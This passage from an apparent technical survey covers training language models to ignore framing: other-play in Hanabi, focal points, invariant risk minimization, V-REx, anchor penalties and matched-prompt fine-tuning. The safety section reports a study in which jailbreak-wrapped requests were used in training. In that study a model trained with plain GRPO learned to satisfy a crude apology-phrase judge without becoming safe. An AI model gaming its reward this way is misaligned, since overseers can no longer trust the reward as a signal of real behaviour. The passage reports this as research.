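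Randomly generated payoffs seldom tie exactly, so a model can usually coordinate on the highest payoff without using a label. For separate relabelling to have an effect, the designer needs to include games with deliberate ties in the training set.

### Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player sees the partner's cards but not their own. The players build five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in the right order, and can score at most 25 points. A player can use a turn to give a hint about the colour or rank of the partner's cards. The colours are interchangeable under the rules, so $\Phi$ consists of the permutations of the colours.

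The researchers tested an existing self-play method called SAD with and without other-play, and with and without an auxiliary task of predicting whether each card was playable. They trained 12 agents for each of the four combinations, varying the network design and random seed. The table gives average scores.

| Method | With its training partner | With the other agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
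| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents trained with self-play alone developed private codes. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another run understood the same hint as "play your second card". Other-play removed such codes and left the score with the training partner almost unchanged. The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, perhaps because it tied the agents' choices to facts about the cards. Combining the two worked best.

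Other-play could not remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that permuting the colours does not change. Agents with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly under other-play, but scores between agents fell as the networks became more complex and learned more such conventions.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% with a self-play bot. On the same deck, the other-play bot scored higher 15 times, lower three times and the same twice. The self-play bot was an earlier published model, so other-play may not have been the only difference. The self-play bot also averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so playing well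 with other agents trained by the same method did not guarantee playing well with people.

### When several optimal policies remain

Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play can itself leave players with incompatible policies. In each round of their two-stage lever game, two players each choose one of two levers. They earn 1 if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before the second round.

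Without shared labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round, which earns 0 on average. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round without needing a name for the lever, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Two players who repeat after a match earn an average total of $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=0.5$, and so do two players who switch. If one repeats and the other switches, they earn $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(0)=-0.5$. Both policies maximize the other-play objective, so separate training runs can learn different ones. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why other-play agents in Hanabi score over 8 points lower with agents from other training runs than with their own partners.

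To address this, Treutlein and colleagues train several policies and select one with a fixed scoring rule. The rule is a randomly initialized neural network, shared by every designer, that scores each possible course of play, and they select the policy with the highest average score. They prove that this solves the problem as Hu and colleagues posed it, but find it unsatisfactory because designers who can agree on an arbitrary scoring rule could have agreed on a lever. A natural preference for simpler policies might justify repeating over switching, but in another of their games every policy that maximizes the other-play objective arbitrarily chooses which player should switch after a failure. They would rather have both players randomize there, which other-play never learns because randomizing earns less reward.

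For a language model, whatever the two copies share from pretraining plays the role of the scoring rule. That shared pretraining might lead two copies of one model to both repeat, while models from different companies might not.

### Focal points

By design, separate relabelling removes information that people use. In a 1960 book, the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where they would go to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement. The most common answer was Grand Central Station. An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, define a coordination game by its labels as well as its payoffs, and assume that both players know them. Under that definition, two payoff-equivalent framings can be different games.

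One of their examples offers two players the choice of Ford, Ferrari, Porsche or Jaguar, with the same prize for matching on any brand. People most often pick Ford, the one ordinary brand. If 70% of partners do so, choosing Ford wins 70% of the time, while a label-blind player who chooses at random wins 25%.

People can also coordinate without labels. When the options pay 10, 10, 10 and 9, the most common choice is 9. A player who sees the options as "any 10" and "the 9" expects 10/3 (about 3.33) if both players choose "any 10", and 9 if both choose "the 9". The same reasoning leads to the tenth lever.

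Bardsley and Ule tested whether people reach such answers by asking what would be best for the pair, which economists call team reasoning, or by assuming that their partner chooses at random. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that amount. Otherwise, each loses the larger number. The pair does best if both say 10. With a random partner, the best choices are 2 and 3, which lose 5.2 on average, while 10 loses 8. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning, which is mildly encouraging for other-play because it also selects the rule that would be best if both players used it.

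Sugden's *A Theory of Focal Points* (1995) has a framework covering both Grand Central Station and the levers. Each player has a private description of the game, in which a random procedure has labelled the strategies. A player chooses a rule for picking a label from any description that might come up, and Sugden asks which rules would be best for the players collectively. Other-play corresponds to the case where the procedure labels the two players' strategies independently.

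In ordinary life, different people's labels are correlated. Suppose each player in the lever game sees one of the nine better levers painted red, and the red lever is the same for both with probability $c$. Pulling the red lever earns $c$ on average, so it beats the tenth lever if $c$ is above 0.9. Without the tenth lever, it beats a random choice if $c$ is above 1/9. Separate relabelling sets $c$ to 1/9, so a model trained that way never learns that a red lever could help the players coordinate.

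Whether a label helps also depends on whether the partner notices it. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, define a player's frame as the set of attributes they think about. If two objects in a collection have an unusual grain and four others are red, players who both choose randomly between the grained objects match half the time, while players who both choose randomly among the red ones match a quarter of the time. Choosing a grained object is therefore better only if the partner has more than an even chance of noticing the grain. Their experiment confirmed that people make this kind of trade-off.

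Labels help less when the players' interests differ. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, found that salient labels often produced coordination when the two players' payoffs were equal, but lost much of their effect when the payoffs differed even slightly.

### How well language models share labels

A label is useful only if both players find the same one salient. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Its score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

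The main comparison used open models such as Llama-3 70B and GPT-oss-120B. When told simply to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, some of which depended on cultural knowledge. Asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their scores to human level or above. Models from the same family also agreed with one another more often.

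More reasoning did not improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long rationale and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. This habit earns full reward in self-play if both copies get the same order, but fails if each gets its own random order. A designer would want separate relabelling to penalize this habit, but it would equally penalize a sensible preference for Ford or Grand Central Station.

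Ignoring labels can greatly reduce a pair's score in a single game. Tewolde and colleagues describe a coordination game in which matching on yellow, blue or green scores 12 points and matching on red scores 10. A pair that ignores labels does best by choosing red. Without the red option, it can only choose at random among the other three colours, and it averages 4 points instead of the 12 it could have scored by using a shared label.

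Repetition makes the loss much smaller. Tewolde and colleagues suggest choosing at random in the first round and then repeating any colour that produced a match. After a failure, each player keeps its own last colour or adopts the partner's, with equal probability. The players fail in the first round with probability 2/3, and each later attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so they lose an average of 4/3 rounds, or 16 points, however long the game lasts.

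### Opponents who respond to the framing

Framing can also change a player's best action when only the other player responds to it. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. Choosing stag earns 4 points if the other hunter also chooses it and 0 otherwise, while choosing hare always earns 3. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability $s$, stag earns $4s$ on average, so it is better only when $s$ is above 0.75.

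Suppose the opponent chooses stag 90% of the time in stories about friends and 30% of the time in stories about business, and that the two kinds of story are equally common.

| Policy | Friends | Business | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stag | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Always hare | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Stag with friends, hare in business | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |

No payoff-invariant policy can average more than 3.0 here, because the average for any fixed mixture of stag and hare lies between those in the first two rows. Responding to the story adds 0.3 points per game. Such opponents are realistic, since GPT-4's play varied with the story in much the same way in Lorè and Heydari's experiments.

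If a designer draws stories independently of opponents during training, the model can't learn that a story helps predict an opponent's choice. If opponents chose stag 60% of the time in every story, the model would earn the most by always choosing hare, and it would go on choosing hare with friends who were likely to choose stag. Matching opponents to stories would teach it to choose stag with those friends, but possibly only as a habit tied to the story.

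Putting evidence about the opponent in the prompt separates the two. Training could vary the story, give the opponent's past choices or its probability of choosing stag, and reward the best response to that information. If the stated probability is 60%, hare is the better choice in both stories. A model that still chooses stag in the story about friends is either using a different probability from the one stated or responding to the wording itself.

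## Invariant risk minimization and its use in language-model training

Randomization breaks the link between a story and the action with the highest payoff, but only a designer who can pair any story with any payoffs can use it. Someone who trains a model on recorded negotiations can't choose the pairings, and friendly stories in that data may tend to occur with games that reward cooperation. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training objective for this situation. It requires the link to be stronger in some parts of the data than in others, because that difference indicates which features the model should ignore.

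### Cows, camels and coloured digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), using the example of a network that sorts pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can rely on the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and the cows stand in pastures in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. The background predicts the animal better in one country than in the other, which suggests that the link is accidental, whereas the animal's shape predicts it equally well in both. Shuffling the two sets of pictures together, which is common practice, hides the difference between the countries.

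Each set of data collected under its own conditions is an environment. Let $\Phi$ be the features that a model extracts from its input, $w$ the predictor that turns those features into an answer, and $R^e$ the average error, or risk, in environment $e$. Ordinary training minimizes the total risk. IRM does the same under an added condition:

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

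The same predictor based on the features must be the best available in every environment. For the usual measures of error, this means that a given value of the features must have the same average outcome in every environment where that value occurs. "Green background" fails this condition because a picture with a green background is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other.

This problem is hard to solve exactly, since each condition contains an optimization of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a dummy number $w$, fixed at 1, and penalizes the model if changing that number would reduce the error in any environment:

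$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy.

Arjovsky and colleagues' main test was Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits sorted into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the class labels at random, so a network that classifies by shape can be at most 75% accurate. Then they coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

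| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM sacrificed some training accuracy but kept most of the rest when the colours switched. A model trained on grey images did better still, but using grey images requires knowing beforehand that colour is irrelevant. Arjovsky and colleagues write that IRM is meant to discover unknown invariances, while techniques such as data augmentation enforce known ones. A designer who wants a policy to ignore action names already knows the invariance.

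### Business stories at 90% and 80%

The same arithmetic applies to games. Suppose half the training games are prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting is dominant, and half are Harmony games, in which cooperating is dominant. In the first environment, 90% of the prisoner's dilemmas come with a business story and 90% of the Harmony games come with a story about friends. In the second environment, both figures are 80%.

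Suppose also that the payoffs are hard to read, perhaps because they sit in a long paragraph and the model has to answer at once. The model identifies the dominant action correctly in 75% of games, and its mistakes are independent of the story. The next table gives the probability that defection is the better action, depending on which information the model uses.

| Evidence | First environment | Second environment |
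|---|---|---|
| Business story | 90% | 80% |
| Payoffs seem to favour defection | 75% | 75% |
| Payoffs seem to favour defection, business story | 96% | 92% |
| Payoffs seem to favour defection, story about friends | 25% | 43% |

Ordinary training pools the two environments. In the pooled data, the story indicates the right action in 85% of games, and the model's reading of the payoffs does so in 75%. When the two conflict, the story is correct in about 65% of cases, so the policy with the highest reward always follows the story. If the pattern is then reversed, so that only 10% of prisoner's dilemmas come with business stories and only 10% of Harmony games come with stories about friends, this policy picks the right action in 10% of games, while a policy that follows the model's reading of the payoffs still does so in 75%.

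Only the second row of the table has the same figure in both environments, so only the reading of the payoffs, used alone, meets IRM's condition. Suppose the practical penalty is computed with "defection is better" coded as +1 and "cooperation is better" as −1. A model that relies on the story and was trained on the pooled data outputs 0.7 for a business story, the average of outcomes that are +1 in 85% of cases and −1 in 15%. The right output would be 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Multiplying the output by 1.14 would therefore reduce the error in the first environment, and multiplying it by 0.86 would reduce the error in the second, so the penalty is positive. A model that uses only the payoffs outputs 0.5, which is right in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

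These numbers match a simplified model of Colored MNIST with two binary signals from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021). The shape signal corresponds to the payoffs and the colour signal to the story.

Ordinary training also favours the payoffs if the model reads them correctly more than 85% of the time, because following them then earns more than following the story. A real model probably finds the payoffs easy to read in some games and hard in others. It might then use them when they are in a two-by-two table but fall back on the story when they are spread over three paragraphs. Its average reward wouldn't reveal this difference.

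Applying IRM to games with each framing as its own environment can leave the policy dependent on the framing. Suppose one environment contains all the business prompts, where defection is better 90% of the time, and another contains all the prompts about friends, where cooperation is. A policy that defects in business and cooperates with friends then makes the best use of the framing in each environment. Because no framing appears in both environments, this policy meets IRM's condition. To prevent this, either each environment has to mix the framings, as in the example, or every framing has to come with the same games.

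### What complete randomization changes

If a designer draws the story independently of the payoffs, each story accompanies each kind of game equally often. Write $Y$ for the better action, $X_1$ for the model's reading of the payoffs and $X_2$ for the story. As long as the story is also unrelated to the model's reading errors,

$$P(Y\mid X_1,X_2)=P(Y\mid X_1).$$

In the example, a model that reads the payoffs as favouring defection is right 75% of the time whichever story it sees, while one that follows the story is right 50% of the time. Ordinary training now favours the payoffs without any environments or penalty, so IRM has nothing to correct. A designer who starts from the first environment can get this result by adding an equally large set with the two stories exchanged, because the story's links of 90% and 10% average to 50%.

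Arjovsky and colleagues also concede that when some predictor can reach zero error in every environment, minimizing the training error is a sensible way to find an invariant predictor, though it may take data from a great many environments. A game with a dominant action meets this condition for any model that can read the payoffs reliably.

A penalty could still help when the randomization is less complete than the designer believes. For example, a language model that writes a story around a finished payoff table might write tenser scenes for games that favour defection. If several models wrote the stories, each writer's output could serve as an environment, since their habits probably differ in strength. (It would be simpler to have them write the stories before drawing the payoffs.)

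Chance also links stories to actions. If each of 1,000 stories appears in 20 prompts, and a coin flip decides which of two actions is better in each prompt, then for about 115 of the stories the same action will be better in at least 14 prompts. A large model could memorize these links. A penalty would help little here because it would rely on estimates of each story's link from the same few prompts. Drawing new payoffs every time a story appears works better.

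Some framings may also be harder than others. Randomization makes the story useless as a guide to the right action, but it doesn't make the model equally good at finding payoffs in a table and in a paragraph of dialogue. A penalty on the difference in performance between framings directly targets this problem.

### More cues than environments

In the example, two environments were enough to expose one misleading cue. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM needs more environments when there are more such cues. They study a model in which some features have a fixed relationship to the answer and others have one that varies by environment. In the linear case, the best solution under IRM's condition ignores the varying features only if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise, it uses some of them because they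 reduce the training error.

An example with two cues and two environments shows why. Each story gets one score for how businesslike it sounds and another for how formal its language is. When defection is better, the two scores average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second. When cooperation is better, they average the negatives of those numbers. Neither cue satisfies the condition alone, because its strength differs between the environments. But the sum of the scores averages 3 in both environments when defection is better and -3 when cooperation is better, so if the scores are equally noisy in both environments, a model can rely on the sum and still satisfy the condition. Adding a third environment where both scores average 2 when defection is better would make the sum fail, because it would average 4 there. No other weighted combination of the scores satisfies the condition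 in all three environments.

A text prompt has many such cues, including tone, length, language, letters, listing order and job titles. With 30 of them, invariant risk minimization would need at least 31 suitably different environments, even in the linear case.

The result for invariant risk minimization is worse in the non-linear case. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor with a very small penalty that uses only the stable features on nearly all the training data but behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor almost everywhere else. It is wrong almost all the time in a test environment that is far enough from the training ones and reverses the correlations strongly enough. The corresponding policy for games would choose actions based on the payoffs in every story it had trained on, but based on the story when the setting was new, such as a hospital ward.

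Their proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Because such a predictor exists, a low penalty on the training framings doesn't guarantee invariance on others. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that this failure goes away if the training environments roughly cover the whole range of possible ones, but in that case ordinary training should do just as well as IRM.

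### When the practical penalty backfires

Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem with IRMv1. Its penalty measures only whether scaling a predictor's whole output up or down would reduce the loss in each environment, so a predictor can satisfy the penalty and still use the misleading signal.

Their counterexample reverses the difficulty of the two signals. In terms of games, the model reads the payoffs correctly 90% of the time, and the story is right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. For each method, the next table gives the model's confidence in its reading of the payoffs, from 0 (a pure guess) to 1 (certainty). It also gives the model's error when the story is right only 10% of the time. The error is half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, and a model that always outputs 0 has an error of 0.5.

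| Method | Story agrees with payoffs | Story conflicts with payoffs | Error with story reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| IRM, solved exactly | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Practical version, very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The practical version of invariant risk minimization produces a model that relies on the story more than ordinary training does. The model is too confident when the signals agree and not confident enough when they conflict. Scaling up its output would hurt in the first case and help in the second, and these effects cancel in both environments, so the penalty is zero. Adding environments doesn't necessarily help. Kamath and colleagues show that the result stays the same however many are added, as long as the story is right more than 72% of the time in each.

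All three predictors still choose the action the payoffs seem to favour, but their confidence is distorted. That matters for a model that samples its answers, or for a game in which one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

The failure was milder in trained networks. When Kamath and colleagues built this case into Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and ordinary training did about equally badly in the test environment. IRMv1 was clearly better on the original task, but Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen its settings partly by its accuracy on the test images. Choosing them by the training objective instead gave a network with a larger test error than one that always outputs 0.

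The exact condition is also fragile. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM finds the right predictor and changed the reliability of the signals by half a percentage point or less, about as much as sampling noise would. After that change, only the predictor that always outputs 0 satisfied the linear form of the condition in all three environments. A softer penalty tolerates some noise, but nobody has a principled way to choose $\lambda$.

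### Equal risk instead of equal predictors

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler penalty, V-REx, which compares how well the model does in each environment:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big[R_e(\theta)\big].$$

In the first game example, following the story gives error rates of 10% and 20%, and following the payoffs gives 25% in both. The story policy has the lower total, 0.30 against 0.50, but its error rates have a variance of 0.0025. The payoff policy therefore has the lower V-REx objective once $\lambda$ exceeds 80.

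Doing so raises the error in both environments. Krueger and colleagues accept that a method that equalizes risk may have to make the model worse where it does best, and they argue that good performance elsewhere sometimes requires this. On Colored MNIST, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy in the test environment with the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen, slightly above IRM's 66.9%. It also beat IRM and ordinary training on simulated control tasks to which Krueger and colleagues had added misleading observations, a setting closer to training a policy with rewards.

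V-REx penalizes differences in risk between environments, whether they come from a cue the model should drop or from one environment being harder. If one environment contains more noise, the penalty can force the model to perform equally badly in all of them. A designer who compares rewards across game framings therefore has to use the same games in each framing, or a difference between the games will look like an effect of the wording.

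### Benchmarks and text

These methods have a poor record against ordinary training on standard benchmarks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, each with several environments, using the same procedures to choose settings for every algorithm. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results on all seven datasets. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of them. Ordinary training, IRM and V-REx scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another on each, and on Colored MNIST all three scored about 52%, barely better than guessing.

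Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for unfamiliar environments is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. A game designer can meet this requirement more easily than most, because new stories are easy to generate. The designer can use one group of held-out stories to choose $\lambda$ and another to measure the result.

Earlier results for IRM on text were mixed. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews them and reports that IRM helped little when researchers used natural categories such as genres as environments, and more when they built environments to differ in a known bias. Grunenwald and colleagues took the second approach. They trained classifiers on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and created a misleading cue in three ways, for instance by inserting a word that went with one class. The inserted word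 was right 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and always wrong in the test.

IRM beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of dataset and cue, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data like the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. When Grunenwald and colleagues made the cue equally strong in both environments, IRM did no better than ordinary training, and its advantage tended to grow as the cue's strength differed more between environments. A cue can be equally strong in every environment without being randomized. If business stories accompany 85% of prisoner's dilemmas in every environment, IRM can't detect a problem, and ordinary training teaches the model to rely on the cue.

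Cues that already carry meaning were harder to remove. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. A classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and 57.4% when it didn't. IRM with a strong penalty narrowed the gap to 72.6% versus 67.1%, but accuracy on reviews without an inserted name fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty didn't reduce overall accuracy, but it left much of the names' effect in place. The word "cooperate" also carries meaning already, so a penalty strong enough to remove its influence might make the model worse at reading ordinary prompts.

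These experiments all used DistilBERT, a small language model, with its weights frozen and a single linear layer on top. This is close to the setting where IRM has the strongest theoretical support. Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction is a more serious concern when the whole model is trained.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, trained a larger model, LLaMA-2-7B, on something much like payoff-equivalent framings. They had a stronger model reduce reasoning problems to their logical structure and rewrite each in four settings: mathematics, medicine, law and science. LLaMA-2-7B then learned from worked solutions to all four versions.

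Their method compares the updates that the four versions call for. For each weight $d$, let $\bar g_d$ be the average gradient and $V_d$ its variance across the versions. The update uses

$$g_d=\bar g_d\,e^{-\tau V_d},\qquad \tau=0.5.$$

If the four gradients are all 1, the variance is 0 and the full update is applied. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is still 1, but the variance is 4 and the update shrinks to about 0.14. On problems unlike those in training, accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning and 73.2% for the best of the other methods tested. Each pass through the data took about twice as long.

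Applying this to games would require care with action names. If the names differ between versions of a game, the correct replies differ too, and so should their gradients. Suppressing every disagreement between these gradients could keep the model from learning to use the names in the current version. Changing the story but keeping the names would avoid this problem.

### Anchored penalties

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most directly relevant to reinforcement learning with varied framings, though it concerns safety rather than games. Wang, Yao and colleagues wanted a model to respond to the underlying request whatever wording surrounds it. They grouped several versions of each request. Some were multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, which a program can mark reliably. Others were open-ended,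 including harmful requests wrapped in common jailbreak templates, and a second language model judged the answers to most of these.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on safety, moral reasoning and school mathematics together for 3,000 steps. They compared plain GRPO, GRPO with a V-REx penalty on the differences between versions, and GRPO with their own penalty, anchor invariance regularization (AIR). All three methods used the same mixed groups, so plain GRPO corresponds to ordinary training on varied framings. A separate, stronger model, GPT-4.1, graded the open-ended answers in the final tests. The table gives the percentage of groups in which the model got every version right. The "unfamiliar" prompts were generated with different models and procedures.

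| Test prompts | GRPO | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar | 71.15 | 35.40 | 84.62 |
| Safety, unfamiliar | 13.73 | 8.82 | 60.78 |
| Moral reasoning, familiar | 34.31 | 7.15 | 59.85 |
| Moral reasoning, unfamiliar | 14.71 | 3.68 | 47.79 |
| Mathematics, familiar | 64.60 | 60.71 | 63.72 |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar | 40.71 | 42.48 | 61.06 |

On safety, plain GRPO trained on mixed prompts did well on the kinds of prompt it had trained on but poorly on new ones. Wang and colleagues found that it still got 73.04% of the unfamiliar safety prompts right when they were scored individually. The group score is much lower because one failure makes the whole group count as failed, which is the right standard for invariance. AIR raised the individual score to 88.24%, while V-REx, which was meant to make the model more consistent, lowered it to 62.25%.

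Wang and colleagues trace V-REx's failure to its symmetry. Take two versions, an anchor with risk $R_a$ that a program can mark reliably, and an open-ended version with risk $R_o$. With two versions, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so the average risk plus the penalty is

$$L=\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\tfrac{\lambda}{4}(R_a-R_o)^2.$$

Suppose the model does better on the anchor, and write $g=R_o-R_a$ for the gap. Differentiating gives

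$$\nabla L=\tfrac12(1-\lambda g)\,\nabla R_a+\tfrac12(1+\lambda g)\,\nabla R_o.$$

Training moves against this gradient, so while $\lambda g$ is below 1, both coefficients are positive and training pushes both risks down. Once $\lambda$ exceeds $1/g$, the coefficient on $\nabla R_a$ turns negative, and raising the anchor's risk lowers the objective.

For example, let the error rate be 0.1 on the anchor and 0.5 on the open version, with $\lambda=5$. The average risk is 0.30 and the penalty is 0.20, so the objective is 0.50. If the anchor's error rate rises to 0.2 and the open version's stays the same, the average risk rises to 0.35 but the penalty falls to 0.1125. The objective improves to about 0.46, even though the only change in the model is that it does worse on the anchor.

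AIR uses a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a fixed number when computing the update. Writing it as $\mathrm{sg}$, the objective becomes

$$L_{\mathrm{AIR}}=\tfrac12(R_a+R_o)+\lambda\big(R_o-\mathrm{sg}[R_a]\big)^2,$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{AIR}}=\tfrac12\nabla R_a+\big(\tfrac12+2\lambda g\big)\nabla R_o.$$

The coefficient on the anchor is now always ½, so the penalty never creates an incentive to make the anchor worse. All the extra pressure is on the open version. Wang and colleagues note that the anchor can still get worse indirectly, because both versions share the same weights and an update that helps one can harm the other.

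This derivation may not fully explain the results. Wang and colleagues gave the AIR penalty a weight of 0.0008. At that weight, the symmetric penalty would favor lowering the anchor's reward only if the gap exceeded 1,250, but rewards in these experiments ranged from −2 to 3.75. If the V-REx runs used a similar weight, something else must have contributed. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards and the penalty in the training code does not exactly match the one in the derivation.

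AIR also acts when the open version seems to do better than the anchor. In that case $g$ is negative, and a large enough penalty makes the model worse at the open version. Wang and colleagues intend this to protect against a judge that the model has learned to fool. In one test they replaced the judge with a crude rule that gave full reward to any answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The model trained with plain GRPO learned to satisfy the rule without becoming safe. The model trained with AIR also satisfied the rule, but it kept its safe behaviour, according to a stricter judge.

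In games, a program can compute the reward exactly under every framing, so there is no judge that the policy could fool. Mathematics is the closer comparison because Wang and colleagues could check most of those answers automatically. The evidence for AIR is weaker there. With GRPO, AIR helped on unfamiliar problems but made almost no difference on familiar ones. With GSPO, a related algorithm, the score on unfamiliar problems was 54.87% without AIR and 51.33% with it. Much of AIR's advantage on safety may come from correcting unreliable rewards, a problem that payoff-based training doesn't have.

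### The payoff matrix as an anchor

The natural anchor for a game is its payoff matrix, with neutral action names and no story. Each group would contain one game, presented as a matrix and in several stories, and the penalty would raise the model's reward in the stories towards its reward on the matrix.

Anchoring the stories to the matrix presupposes that the model plays the matrix well. Nie and colleagues' model solved few random matrices before training, so matching that play would do little to improve its play in the stories. The anchor could even hold the model back, because AIR's two-way penalty would also penalize improvement when a familiar setting helps the model find the better action. Since the rewards are exact, a designer could apply the penalty only when the model does worse in a story than on the matrix. It would also make sense to train on matrices first and add the penalty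 once the model plays them well.

Using the matrix as the standard also assumes that it contains everything that should affect the choice. A matrix is itself a framing, and the results of *GT-HarmBench* suggest that it makes models more calculating. If the reward counts only the model's own points, training with the matrix as the standard could make the model play that way in every story.

Earning equal reward in every story doesn't guarantee that a policy is payoff-invariant. Two copies of a model can use the story to choose where to meet and earn full reward in every story, so V-REx and AIR both give a penalty of zero. To detect this dependence on the story, training has to compare the model's actions across versions of the same game.

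## Training on matched prompts when only some differences should be ignored

One way to make a model treat two versions of a prompt alike is to train on both and compare its answers. Demir, Shen and colleagues did this in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), using prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. A model should explain mortgages the same way to a man and a woman, but a request for notable female filmmakers needs a different list from a request for male ones. The training therefore has to remove differences between answers only where race or gender is irrelevant to the request.

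### Invariant, dependent and agnostic pairs

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts from four public datasets, 1,636 about race (black or white) and 946 about gender (female or male). One language model wrote the two versions of each prompt. Another labelled the pairs, following a policy the researchers developed with domain experts.

| Label | Pairs | How the two answers should relate | Example |
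|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Different, because a correct answer depends on the attribute | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

The labelling model could call a pair dependent only if it named the specific content that should differ. Unclear cases were labelled agnostic. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels rest on contestable views about when race or gender should matter.

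They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. The resulting model treated the groups similarly but wasn't very helpful. They then trained it with GRPO, putting both versions of each prompt in the same batch. The main experiments used only invariant pairs.

### Why GRPO lets the answers drift apart

GRPO standardizes each answer's reward within the group of answers to the same prompt, here 16 of them. With $\bar r$ for the group's average reward and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation, answer $i$ counts as

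$$\hat r_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}.$$

Each version of the prompt has its own group, average and standard deviation. The update does not depend on how answers differ between the versions, so putting both in the batch does not make the model consistent.

The rewards came from Skywork, a network trained on preferences between pairs of answers to score how good an answer is (a reward model). Suppose it gives a warm reply 3 points and a plain list 2 points when the prompt mentions a woman, and the reverse when it mentions a man. Each prompt's two replies average 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so after standardizing, the warm reply scores +1 for the woman and −1 for the man. GRPO then trains the model being tuned to answer the two people differently. If the reward model instead added a point to every answer for the man, standardizing would remove the extra point, so it would not affect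 training.

Demir and colleagues used Skywork to score the same answers under two versions of each prompt, which differed in race or gender. The answers contained no wording about race or gender that would need to change between versions. On average, Skywork scored an answer 0.243 points higher under the white prompt than under the black one, and 0.236 points higher under the male prompt than under the female one.

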